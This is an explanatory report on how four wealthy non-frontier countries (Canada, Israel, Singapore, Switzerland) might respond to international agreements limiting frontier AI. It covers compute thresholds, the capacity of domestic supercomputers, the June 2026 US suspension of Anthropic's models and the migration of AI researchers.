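# Canada, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland in international AI agreements

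## Which countries are these, and what could an AI agreement ask of them?

Canada, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland are wealthy countries with strong AI researchers, and each has a company or public laboratory that trains language models. None of them has a developer of the most capable systems, called frontier AI, which come mostly from the United States and China.

Several researchers have proposed an international agreement under which states would limit or forgo frontier AI development, usually with inspections or other checks. No such agreement exists. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a full draft of one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but conceded that the political will for it was missing. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards AI much smarter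 than humans as a threat to human survival.

Their draft centres on the United States and China, but they do not think those two would be enough. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. A joint pause with no enforcement elsewhere would last until the next closest developer caught up, "likely in a couple of years". That second figure is a rough judgement from late 2025 that nobody can test, but it explains why other countries matter. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, likewise assumes that some states with much smaller but real capabilities might stay outside a treaty that China and the NATO countries had signed.

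### Frontier AI, training compute and chips

A language model is a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Developers write these large totals as powers of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is ten times 10^25 FLOP.

"Frontier" refers to the most capable models at a given time, so its meaning shifts, but a law needs a fixed threshold. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, sets one at 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 operations carries systemic risk. Such thresholds become outdated because the compute needed for a given level of capability falls, by about threefold each year according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues. A model below the threshold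 today may therefore match one that was above it not long ago.

Training at this scale takes a warehouse of specialised chips. If an H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia, completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, one chip would need almost 8,000 years to reach 10^26 operations. Thirty thousand chips would need a little over three months. Scher and colleagues put the price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so thirty thousand would cost over $900 million, not counting the building or electricity.

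Few places have the chips, the money and the people together. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. The group that matters most to frontier work probably numbers in the hundreds. Funding is concentrated in the same places. One American venture, the Stargate Project, plans $500 billion of AI infrastructure, equal to about three quarters of Singapore's annual GDP. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) finds that only the United States and China seek to dominate the frontier. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that middle powers cannot match either country across the whole chain of AI technology. These findings leave open what each of the four countries could train on a smaller budget.

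### Small states or middle powers?

Two existing labels could describe countries in this position, but people dispute both. A small state, in the usual sense, cannot change the international system alone and works through institutions, coalitions or protectors. In RSIS's *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), Pong Soon Wu, a doctoral student in Singapore, counts Singapore and Switzerland as small states because such states often depend on larger powers for security, markets and technology. But Wu sets no ceiling on population or income, and the commentary's other cases range from Estonia to Sweden. Countries depend on larger powers to different degrees, and Canada does so heavily.

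"Middle power" is an even looser term. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that international-relations scholars have not agreed on a definition. Some define it by military and material strength, others by regional influence, conduct in multilateral bodies, or whether a state calls itself one.

Writers on AI have borrowed the term and narrowed it. Leicht, in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, uses it for advanced economies that do not develop frontier systems. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning*, he and Dean Ball use it for countries with "significant institutional and industrial capacity" but without the capability to develop frontier AI. Schwab and colleagues object to using wealth as a test because it would leave out Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting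 some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in their sample.

Their own definition, from August 2026, is based on a country's position in the AI industry. An AI middle power is a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has some leverage, through its market, regional influence or regulation, over how companies deploy models and what developers must demonstrate. This is the most useful definition available for a question about treaties, because it classifies countries by their role in the industry a treaty would regulate. But it is very broad. The sample of twenty includes countries as different as Kenya and France, as well as all four countries here, so the label is little help in predicting how any one of them would behave in a negotiation.

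Other lists differ. Chatham House includes Canada, Israel and Singapore in its table of middle powers but omits Switzerland, although it discusses a Swiss model. *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) names Canada and Israel among the "so-called" middle powers.

### The four compared

The table's population and GDP figures are rounded. Canada's GDP is the International Monetary Fund's projection as given in Bursa's *The world's largest economies in 2026*. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. In 2024 a group of these institutes founded an international network. The NPT is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, under which most states renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspections.

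| | Canada | Israel | Singapore | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | about 41 million | about 10 million | about 6 million | about 9 million |
| GDP, 2026 | $2.4 trillion | $0.72 trillion | $0.66 trillion | over $1 trillion |
| Best-known AI firm or public model | Cohere (firm) | AI21 Labs (firm) | SEA-LION (public model for Southeast Asian languages) | Apertus (fully open public model) |
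| AI safety institute or equivalent | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Not a founder of the 2024 network | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Not a founder of the 2024 network |
| Main security ties | NATO member; joint air defence with the United States | US military aid and cooperation, without a mutual-defence treaty | No mutual-defence treaty; US forces use its bases; consultation pact with Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Malaysia | Neutral; partner of NATO but not a member |
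| NPT status | Party, without nuclear weapons | Not a party | Party, without nuclear weapons | Party, without nuclear weapons |

Canada fits poorly with the other three because its economy is more than three times the size of Israel's or Singapore's and it belongs to the G7, a club of large advanced democracies. As a member, it took part when the group wrote the Hiroshima Process, a 2023 set of rules for the most advanced AI systems.

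Canada also comes closest to hosting a frontier developer. Schwab and colleagues call it a boundary case because Cohere, based in Toronto, trains and releases general-purpose models, but outside estimates put its compute below California's threshold of 10^26 operations. Since the classification depends on estimates and a fixed threshold, one large training run could move Canada out of the category. In late October 2026 Ottawa announced an investment of C$1.6 billion (about US$1.1 billion) in Cohere, according to an AFP report in The Standard, *From minerals to AI, EU and Canada to forge new alliance*. That is roughly the price of the chips in the calculation above, though Cohere has many other expenses.

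Israel is also an outlier, in security. It is the only one of the four outside the NPT, and Chatham House describes its AI strategy as "highly securitized", with ambitions to be an "AI superpower". Schwab and colleagues left defence and national-security instruments out of their comparative mapping because governments often do not publish them, so the mapping covers Israel least well in the area its strategy focuses on most.

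### Five things an agreement could ask

A restraint agreement could ask a country in this position to forgo large training runs, restrict research, control chips and data centres, host or staff institutions, and lend political support. The draft by Scher and colleagues is a good source of examples because it is severe and detailed. A milder treaty would ask for less in each area.

A country with no large training runs may still lose something by forgoing them, depending on where the ceiling is set. The draft bans any run above 10^24 FLOP and puts runs between 10^22 and 10^24 under approval and monitoring. That ceiling is a hundredth of the Californian threshold and would rule out a model such as China's DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24. On present estimates, a cap at 10^26 would not have stopped anything Cohere has trained, but a cap at 10^24 would probably end its freedom to train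 large new models. Public projects such as Apertus and SEA-LION would also have to check their size against a treaty. Finke expects the ceiling to rise in steps as the parties' conditions for safe development are met, which would make the sacrifice temporary if the parties could agree on the conditions.

The same threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency is the reason for restricting research. If it continues, a cap on compute will limit AI capabilities less each year, and inspectors will have to watch ever smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues therefore want a narrow legal ban on research that advances general capabilities, though they admit that such bans are controversial and "normally a bad idea". Each party would need a domestic agency that knows the researchers in neighbouring fields and can impose penalties. Verification could include interviews of scientists by American and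 Chinese officials, checks on where those scientists now work, and resident auditors in some organisations.

The draft also covers work that crosses borders. If a company in one country hires an employee in a second who operates chips in a third, all three states would have to prevent the banned activity. This may well be the harder request for Canada, Israel and Switzerland, because researchers are a large part of their AI capacity, and a scientist can do restricted work for a foreign employer without any large computer in their home country.

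Chips and data centres raise a different difficulty, because a country would have to police foreign companies on its territory as well as its own. The draft would require governments to locate existing AI chips, track new ones and let inspectors verify their use. It prohibits keeping more than the equivalent of sixteen H100s together outside monitored facilities. A university department could afford that half a million dollars of equipment, so the rule would affect far more than the giant data centres. Parties would also apply export controls, requiring licences to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to states outside the agreement. Singapore has the most at stake. RSIS counts more than 70 data centres and over 25 undersea cables there, and notes that the city hosts both large American and large Chinese technology firms. Switzerland would have to open Alps, one of the world's most powerful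 supercomputers, to some form of inspection.

The request to host and staff institutions looks the most like an opportunity. The draft sets up a technical body to coordinate inspections and test models. Inspectors of a suspected site must be acceptable to both the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection, which seems to favour experts from countries that neither regards as an opponent. Scher and colleagues also mention moving key AI infrastructure to third countries, where others could seize or destroy it if its owner quit the treaty, though they left this option out of the draft. Hosting that infrastructure would be much more dangerous than hosting a conference centre. Hosting would also give a country little say, because the governing council begins with two members, the United States and China, which may admit others and which receive everything the technical body learns.

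Political support, such as a signature on a declaration, a vote, a speech or pressure on a hesitant neighbour, is the easiest thing for these countries to give. On 9 November 2026 Canada joined five other governments and a group of AI companies in a French-led statement, which the office of the Prime Minister of Canada published as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories promised common methods for evaluating frontier models and shared publication of non-sensitive results, but they did not promise to limit anything. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a law and technology centre at the University of Ottawa, backed the statement's content but expected it to fail without regulators to follow it up.

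Wider evidence gives his doubt some support. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions across their twenty jurisdictions were in binding law. Outside the European Union, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required model developers to evaluate their models. All four countries would therefore have to write new law before they could carry out most of the heavier requests. Some authors want political support to go beyond endorsement. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* recommends that middle powers begin a binding agreement among themselves before either superpower cooperates.

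The four countries could respond differently to the five requests, and each could accept some and refuse others. A government could accept chip counts, for example, but refuse to let foreigners interview its scientists. It could also host a body it has not joined, as Switzerland hosted the United Nations' European headquarters in Geneva for decades before becoming a member in 2002.

The four countries split over two AI texts in November 2026. Canada signed the Paris statement on its first day. Israel, Singapore and Switzerland did not, though it remains open to them. Less than a week later, Israel and Singapore signed an American-led declaration on securing the supply chains behind AI. Canada and Switzerland are not among the ten signatories listed in Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Neither text restrains frontier development, so the signatures are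 weak evidence of how these countries would respond to a treaty that did.

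## Can they train frontier models on their own?

None of the four countries can train a frontier model alone today. In Switzerland, which has the best-documented public effort, universities have trained a large language model from scratch on a state-funded supercomputer. Canada has promised more money, but much of the hardware it is meant to fund is not yet in place. Singapore's government has decided not to compete on spending, and Israel has left much of the development to private companies.

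### Money promised and machines running

According to Brookings, the American companies Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle are expected to spend more than US$700 billion on capital investment in 2026. That includes land, buildings and chips for running models as well as training them, so it overstates the cost of any one frontier model. It is still about 500 times the C$2 billion (roughly US$1.4 billion) that the Canadian government has committed to computing power over several years. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*, Tony Oweke contrasts the same C$2 billion with the C$13 billion that Meta has committed to a single data centre in Alberta.

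The Canadian government wants sovereign compute, which is computing capacity that a state owns or legally controls, so that no foreign government or firm can withdraw it. Oweke points out that this capacity will be smaller than what American cloud companies rent out, and probably more expensive. Money spent on it also cannot go toward helping Canadian firms use AI.

Canada has a C$890 million programme to build a public supercomputer, but at the end of October 2026 the government had not chosen the institution that would lead the project. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, expected a choice "early in the new year", BetaKit reported. Canada has also joined a European network of 14 supercomputers, and Canadian researchers and businesses can apply for time on JUPITER, a powerful machine in Germany. That should help with research, but training a frontier model requires months of exclusive use, which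 an applicant for a shared machine is unlikely to get.

The November 2026 budget includes a much larger figure, 500 megawatts of sovereign capacity for Canadian AI companies. According to *Investing In Intelligence* (2026), a summary of the budget by the law firm Gowling WLG, the government intends to attract private money with backstops (promises to cover some of an investor's losses) and offtake agreements (promises to buy capacity in advance). It has not yet said which projects qualify or who could use them. The budget also highlights a 1.2-gigawatt site that the telecoms company Bell Canada plans in Saskatchewan, a private investment of C$52.5 billion. Adding up Canadian announcements risks double counting, because the budget repeats several earlier ones, including the stake in Cohere.

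Switzerland's supercomputer, Alps, is already running at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano and has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips. Researchers at the country's two federal technology institutes, ETH Zurich and EPFL, used up to 4,096 of them to train Apertus, which they released in September 2025. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of the model, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The team published its code, data preparation scripts and intermediate versions as well as the finished models, which few developers do. It also excluded text from the training data if it came from websites whose owners had blocked AI crawlers.

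The Swiss model Apertus has users but has not caught up with commercial models. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports that it has been downloaded more than four million times but that weaknesses on key tasks still limit its competitiveness. When ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS (2026) released version 1.5 in July, which added images and audio, project co-leader Imanol Schlag said Apertus was "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive documents without sending them to a commercial provider.

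The team is already training Apertus 2.0 on thousands of Alps chips and plans to release it in 2027. In Blick's *Apertus 2.0*, Schlag calls it the largest model the project can train on its own infrastructure. Assodigitale's *Apertus resta un modello di ricerca* (2026), a machine-written summary of an Italian news report, gives a planned size of 500 to 700 billion parameters. If that is right, the compute will grow less than the size suggests, because the design uses only some of the parameters for each piece of text. Alps also has to serve climate science, astrophysics, biology and other fields.

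Singapore has money but is spending it on things other than training frontier models. In its 2024 budget, the government promised more than S$1 billion over five years for AI computing, talent and industry. Josephine Teo, the digital minister, said in May 2026 that Singapore could not match the biggest spenders on AI and would not try, according to GovInsider's *In a two-horse AI race, not hitching a ride is the way*. The government is concentrating on testing AI and using it in logistics, advanced manufacturing, healthcare and finance.

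Singapore's SEA-LION developers trained the first small versions of their models from scratch, then built later ones on open models from foreign companies such as Google and Alibaba. Adapting a model takes a small fraction of the compute needed to train one, but it leaves Singapore dependent on others to train the next base model.

In January 2025 the Israel Innovation Authority, a government agency, chose the cloud company Nebius to build Israel's national supercomputer, a public-private project with a planned cost of about $140 million. The state is paying roughly a third. At the H100 price in the previous section, the full $140 million would buy about 4,500 chips, less than half as many as Alps has. Nvidia also runs its own supercomputer in the country, Israel-1. It adds to the computing power in Israel, but Nvidia, an American company, decides who uses it.

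### How long would Alps need?

Because the Swiss team published so much, anyone can work out how far Alps is from the frontier. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. The larger Apertus has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens:

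6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Hernández-Cano and colleagues counted the operations in more detail and got 6.74 × 10^24, about 7 percent more. Both figures are below the European Union's threshold of 10^25 but more than six times the 10^24 ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. An agreement on those terms would have banned Apertus, although nobody regards it as a frontier model.

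Suppose Switzerland wanted to train a model using 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is five times California's threshold and about what outside analysts estimated for Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in 2025. Leading developers rarely publish their compute, so the largest training runs of late 2026 may use far more.

The next thing to settle is how fast each chip works in practice. The Apertus team measured 723 tokens per second per chip when 4,096 chips ran together. Its own total works out at about 4.5 × 10^11 operations per token, so each chip completed about 3.25 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Nvidia rates the chip at roughly 9.9 × 10^14 for this kind of arithmetic, which means a utilisation of about 33 percent. If all 10,752 chips kept up that rate, Alps would complete 3.5 × 10^18 operations a second:

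(5 × 10^26) ÷ (3.5 × 10^18) = 1.43 × 10^8 seconds, or about four and a half years

This estimate is optimistic about Alps because it leaves out breakdowns, other users, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and any efficiency lost by linking more chips. The Apertus team thought 90 days on 4,096 chips was realistic for its own run after allowing for overheads, which implies about 2.1 × 10^14 operations per chip per second. The table applies both rates to the same 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

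| Hardware | Chips | Without interruptions | With overheads like those of Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The part of Alps used for Apertus | 4,096 | 12 years | 18 years |
| All of Alps | 10,752 | 4.5 years | 7 years |
| JUPITER | about 24,000 | 2 years | 3 years |
| Canada's planned 500 megawatts, all used for one run | about 500,000 | 36 days | 55 days |

The Canadian row is based on chips like those in Alps, each using one kilowatt including networking and cooling. The Apertus team allowed 560 watts for the chip module alone. On these assumptions, 500 megawatts is plenty of electricity for such a run. But half a million chips would cost about $16 billion at the H100 price, more than ten times Ottawa's C$2 billion, and the investors who paid for them would want to serve customers. The plan also doesn't guarantee that the chips would be on one site or that one company could use them all.

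Better engineering would help Alps somewhat. When the Apertus team tried a less precise number format on its smaller model, speed rose by about 26 percent, but training deteriorated and the team switched back. Even with no improvement, the whole of Alps could train a model past California's 10^26 threshold in 11 to 17 months if it did nothing else. So Alps could matter to treaty inspectors even though it can't keep up with American companies.

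### Do falling costs close the gap?

If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling about threefold a year, small states could reach any fixed level of capability by waiting. A capability that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.9 × 10^25 in three years, and the whole Alps supercomputer could complete such a run in two to three months.

Better methods alone won't bring these countries to the frontier, because the leaders benefit from them too and keep buying chips. If the leaders tripled their training compute each year, their largest run after three years would be 27 times bigger, at 1.35 × 10^28 FLOP, and Switzerland's Alps supercomputer would need about 120 years to match it. The tripling is only an illustration, and growth could slow if investors lose patience. But a country that doesn't expand its computer could catch up in raw compute only if the leaders drastically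 cut the size of their runs.

Small teams also need a way to learn better methods. Anton Leicht, who writes about middle powers, argues that developers behind the frontier have kept up partly by studying frontier models and training their own models on those models' answers. He estimates that they are about four months behind and expects the gap to grow as American companies restrict access.

A country can also skip training and download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its parameters. In July 2026 a Chinese developer released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and GovInsider reports that analysts rate it close to the best American models. Brookings notes that such models cost very little to obtain, which weakens the commercial case for spending heavily on another one. This is probably the cheapest way for any of the four to get strong AI, but it depends on foreign companies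 continuing to publish their best models.

For a restraint agreement, whether a country can reach a given level of capability matters more than how it ranks against the leading developers. If a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP proved dangerous, it would still be dangerous after American companies had trained bigger ones. The Swiss team might be able to reproduce it on a public machine the size of Alps about three years later, provided they had learned the better methods.

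### What would a joint project cost?

A rich country could afford one frontier-scale training run. At the per-chip speed achieved in training Apertus, finishing 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would take about 178,000 chips costing $5.6 billion, or less than 1 percent of Singapore's yearly GDP. Staying at the frontier also requires many experiments, a new and larger run every few months, and salaries high enough to keep the best engineers.

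Leicht estimates that this would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years, a figure he calls an educated guess. Spread evenly, that is $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what the five American companies expect to spend in 2026. If one country paid the full amount alone, it would spend about 5 percent of GDP each year in Canada's case, 12 percent in Switzerland's, 17 percent in Israel's and 19 percent in Singapore's.

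Leicht's ideal coalition for training a frontier model is the European Union, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Japan. Canada is the only one of the four countries on that list. He suspects that Britain, South Korea and Japan would prefer their own deals with Washington, which would leave Canada and as much of Europe as would join. The members would buy about three million of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips, hire leading engineers and let them operate like a private company. Treasuries would have to fund the model as they fund warplanes, for security and without expecting a profit. Leicht thinks every six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the cost.

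The plan depends most on American consent. The project would need Nvidia's chips and, at least in the beginning, American coding agents, the AI systems that now do much of the programming at frontier companies. Washington could withhold both, impose tariffs or share less intelligence. To counter this, Leicht proposes that the coalition threaten to withhold things the American industry needs, such as Dutch chipmaking machines and South Korean memory chips. Brookings advises against using those supplies as leverage, because that would invite the confrontation the allies want to avoid. To show how far the dependence goes, it cites Noetra, a Japanese project whose planned cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips would remain exposed to American jurisdiction.

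Leicht himself thinks the joint project probably will not happen. He would rather see countries build data centres for American companies and demand in return the right to buy any model sold in the United States. That would be far cheaper, but it depends on the companies being able to keep such a promise, which one of them could not have done in June 2026.

### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was released for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

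Three days later, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all customers, including Americans, while keeping its other models available.

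Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and their report prompted the US order to suspend access. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the finding narrow and argued that the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. It later tested the method on weaker models and found that several could identify the same software flaws. Anthropic is describing its own product here, though it also reports that government researchers judged the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

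Access returned in stages, starting with US organisations. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to some of them, about 100 according to reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day, after an absence of almost three weeks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company was still discussing with the government when Mythos could go to its international partners.

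The US government attached conditions when it lifted the controls. In a letter quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on releases of future models as well. The newspaper describes the order as the first major use of American export-control law against AI models themselves, after years of controls on chips. More interventions may follow. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of approved partners.

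Before June, the argument for sovereign compute rested mostly on what Washington might do. The June suspension gave its supporters an example, as the order made no exception for allies and came without notice. Oweke cites the suspension and the trade war with the United States as reasons for Canada's interest in its own capacity. In Switzerland, Schlag defended Apertus in October by arguing that access to foreign AI is not guaranteed, and Blick cited the suspension as the prominent example.

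Owning their own machines would give the four countries only partial protection. A Canadian or Swiss office running a downloaded model on a domestic computer would have carried on as usual during the June suspension. But none of the four had a model that could replace Mythos, and more data centres would not have produced one. The United States could also refuse to sell them the next generation of chips. The suspension is therefore a good reason to own enough computing power to run capable open models, but a much weaker reason to try to train frontier models.

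Governments that have just decided to buy more compute so that Washington cannot cut them off may be reluctant to accept a restraint agreement that lets foreign inspectors count it or limits how they use it. They might be more willing if the agreement also guaranteed them access to the models that remained legal. The Swiss model Apertus would exceed the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, so this is already a practical question for Switzerland at least.

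## Where do their AI researchers end up?

None of the four countries is losing AI researchers quickly. In the best recent data, each country's net change over 2025 was less than half a percent of the researchers working there, and Switzerland gained slightly. But a net figure can hide the loss of a few very good people, and it doesn't show who employs those who stay. For example, a researcher in Google's Zurich office appears in the data as Swiss talent, although an American company decides what she works on.

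### Two ways of counting

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), uses two private datasets that define AI talent very differently. Zeki, a company that sells talent data, looks for people who have contributed to new AI research, datasets or models. It has found about 658,000 of them outside China, according to Stanford HAI, and assigns each to the country where they worked that year, regardless of their citizenship or where they studied. LinkedIn counts members whose profiles list two AI engineering skills or show that they have ever held an AI job, which includes data scientists. Zeki's group is therefore closer to AI researchers, while LinkedIn's is closer to the wider AI workforce.

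| 2025 | Canada | Israel | Singapore | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors and inventors (Zeki) | 31,450 | 5,190 | 6,610 | 9,980 |
| Per 100,000 inhabitants | 76.2 | 52.0 | 109.5 | 110.5 |
| Net change from migration over the year | −85 | −23 | −31 | +3 |
| Net change as a share of the total | −0.3% | −0.4% | −0.5% | +0.03% |
| AI talent as a share of LinkedIn members | 1.0% | 2.1% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
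| Net AI migration per 10,000 LinkedIn members | +0.07 or +1.23 | −1.01 | +0.90 or +1.36 | +2.45 or +1.72 |

Stanford HAI prints the flows as twelve-month averages, such as −7.08 for Canada. Every country's figure is a multiple of one twelfth, so these are almost certainly yearly totals divided by twelve, and the third row of the table shows them multiplied by twelve. Singapore and Israel lose more for their size than Canada, although Canada's loss looks the largest on Stanford's chart. The numbers are so small that one new laboratory could change the sign for Switzerland or Singapore.

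Both datasets show Israel losing people and Switzerland gaining them. Canada and Singapore lose people in Zeki's data but gain them in LinkedIn's. These two countries may be attracting engineers and data scientists while some of their researchers leave. The difference could also be noise, since two charts in the same Stanford HAI chapter give different values for the same year. That is why three of the cells above hold two numbers. The OECD's public AI statistics have also relied on LinkedIn for migration, so they aren't an independent check.

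Both datasets depend on profiles that people update late, especially after losing a job. Zeki assumes that a person with no new entry hasn't moved, so it still counts some recent emigrants in the country they left. Zeki also excludes China, which probably matters most for Singapore because it recruits many Chinese students and researchers. Neither dataset measures migration from the country where people studied, so neither can show what share of the people a country trained have left. Both also give everyone equal weight, regardless of experience or achievement.

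Net migration to the United States has slowed sharply, from an annual rate of about 3,900 people at its 2022 peak to 312 in 2025, according to Zeki. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* describes an 89 percent drop since 2017 in researchers and developers "moving to the United States", but its chart shows net flows, so people leaving the country could account for part of the drop. International moves by AI talent also fell by 12 percent in 2025, and moves by people with doctorates fell by 19 percent, according to the consultancy BCG (2026). BCG's *Top Talent Tracker Q2 2026* (2026) shows English-speaking destinations losing ground to continental Europe. These changes are good for Switzerland, but they also make 2025 a poor basis for predicting the next ten years.

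### Brain drain does not fit all four

Canada complains mostly about losing people it has trained. *Reversing the Brain Drain* (Spicer, Olmstead and Goodman, 2018) examined the LinkedIn profiles of graduates from three leading Canadian universities. About a quarter of the science and engineering graduates were working abroad, as were about two thirds of the software engineers. The study is old and covers far more than AI, but it measures how many graduates work abroad, which the newer datasets do not. Immigration has made up for much of the loss. Canada had a strong net inflow of AI researchers around 2020, and it still has more per inhabitant than the United States, which has 65 per 100,000.

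Israel's recent departures have a more obvious cause, the war with Hamas. The Israel Innovation Authority counted about 8,300 technology workers who left for a year or longer between October 2023, when the war began, and July 2024, roughly 2 percent of the sector's workforce. That figure doesn't subtract arrivals, and most of those who left were probably not AI researchers. Israel still has the highest concentration of AI talent of any country in LinkedIn's data. Its much lower rank in Zeki's data may reflect an industry that builds products more than it publishes research, and Zeki has no access to classified military research.

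Singapore attracts AI researchers from abroad, and some of them later leave. In 2025, 4.7 percent of its job advertisements mentioned AI skills, the highest share among the countries that Stanford HAI lists, compared with 3.0 percent in Canada and 1.6 percent in Switzerland. The government wants to triple the country's AI workforce to 15,000, according to RSIS. Some departures are a normal result of recruiting abroad. An Indian student who earns a doctorate in Singapore and then takes a job in California counts as a loss for Singapore, even though she might never have gone there if it didn't recruit abroad.

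Switzerland is the clearest exception to the idea of a brain drain. About 44 percent of the people Zeki counts there have a doctorate, compared with 33 to 37 percent in the other three countries. Most professors and doctoral students at ETH Zurich come from abroad, and Swiss employers can hire European Union citizens without the quotas that apply to other foreigners. But interface's *Talent in, talent out* finds that the share of its AI professionals trained within Switzerland is growing.

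### Why people leave

Ilya Sutskever's career shows how several causes combine. He grew up partly in Israel, moved to Canada as a teenager and took his degrees at the University of Toronto. In 2012 he, Alex Krizhevsky and their supervisor Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet, an image-recognition program that convinced much of the field to adopt neural networks. The three formed a company, which Google bought the next year mainly to hire them. Sutskever left for California and co-founded OpenAI in 2015. He would count as Canadian in a tracker based on degrees but American in one based on employers.

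Pay was one reason. OpenAI, then a non-profit that had to publish its highest salaries, paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016, far more than any Canadian university could offer. But he told the *New York Times* that he had turned down offers several times larger, so pay explains why researchers leave universities better than it explains which company they choose.

Access to compute has since become a stronger reason to leave. Krizhevsky trained AlexNet in under a week on two Nvidia gaming cards that a student could buy, while training Apertus took thousands of data-centre chips. Researchers who want to work on the largest models have only a few possible employers, all based outside these four countries.

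Those employers also have data and colleagues that universities lack. Millions of people use their products every day, which shows the developers where a model fails. Much of the practical knowledge about running a very large training job is never published, and newcomers learn it from people who have done it. If the group that matters most to frontier work numbers only in the hundreds, as Scher and colleagues think, leaving it means giving up a lot, even for someone who would rather live in Montreal.

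Visa rules make it easier for some nationalities to move to the United States. Under the North American trade agreement, Canadian professionals can get an American work permit without a lottery or an annual cap. Singapore's trade agreement with the United States reserves 5,400 visas a year for Singaporeans. Most Israelis and Swiss have no equivalent and often need an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, which is allocated by lottery. In September 2025 the Trump administration put a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B petitions, too late in the year to explain much of the fall in Zeki's 2025 figures. American restrictions can also help other countries recruit. When Canada offered 10,000 work permits to H-1B holders in 2023, applicants took them all within two days, though some may not have moved.

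Acquisitions move people in groups. The Council on Foreign Relations says American companies came to profit from Canadian discoveries mainly by buying Canadian research ventures and recruiting researchers directly. Google's purchase of the three-person Toronto company is an early example, but only some of its staff had to emigrate. Hinton kept his university post and divided his time between Toronto and Google.

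### Working for an American lab without leaving

Hinton's arrangement is now common. Google employs thousands of people in Zurich, one of its largest engineering sites outside the United States. OpenAI opened an office there in late 2024 with three researchers it had hired from Google DeepMind, and Meta hired all three about six months later. They worked for three American companies within a year, but neither job change would count as emigration if they stayed in Zurich.

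The other countries have similar offices. Google and Nvidia do AI research in Toronto, and Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have large development centres in Israel. Sutskever's newest company, Safe Superintelligence, set up in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv in 2024, so Israelis can join it without moving to California. Google DeepMind announced a research lab in Singapore in late 2025. Unlike the others, Singapore also has Chinese employers. RSIS notes that Huawei established a cloud and AI lab there in 2019.

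These offices benefit their host countries through taxes and high salaries, and some of their researchers also teach. Joelle Pineau helped lead Meta's AI research while she was a professor at McGill University in Montreal, then joined the Canadian company Cohere in 2025 as its chief AI officer. Cohere might have found her harder to hire if Meta had required her to move to California.

A foreign company with a laboratory in one of these countries owns the laboratory's results and can close it. DeepMind opened its first laboratory outside Britain in Edmonton in 2017 and shut it in early 2023. The US government also has some control. Under its June 2026 order against Anthropic, a Swiss citizen working for the company in Zurich would have lost access to Anthropic's two newest models. Having a researcher in Switzerland doesn't give the Swiss government a working copy of the systems she knows how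 to build.

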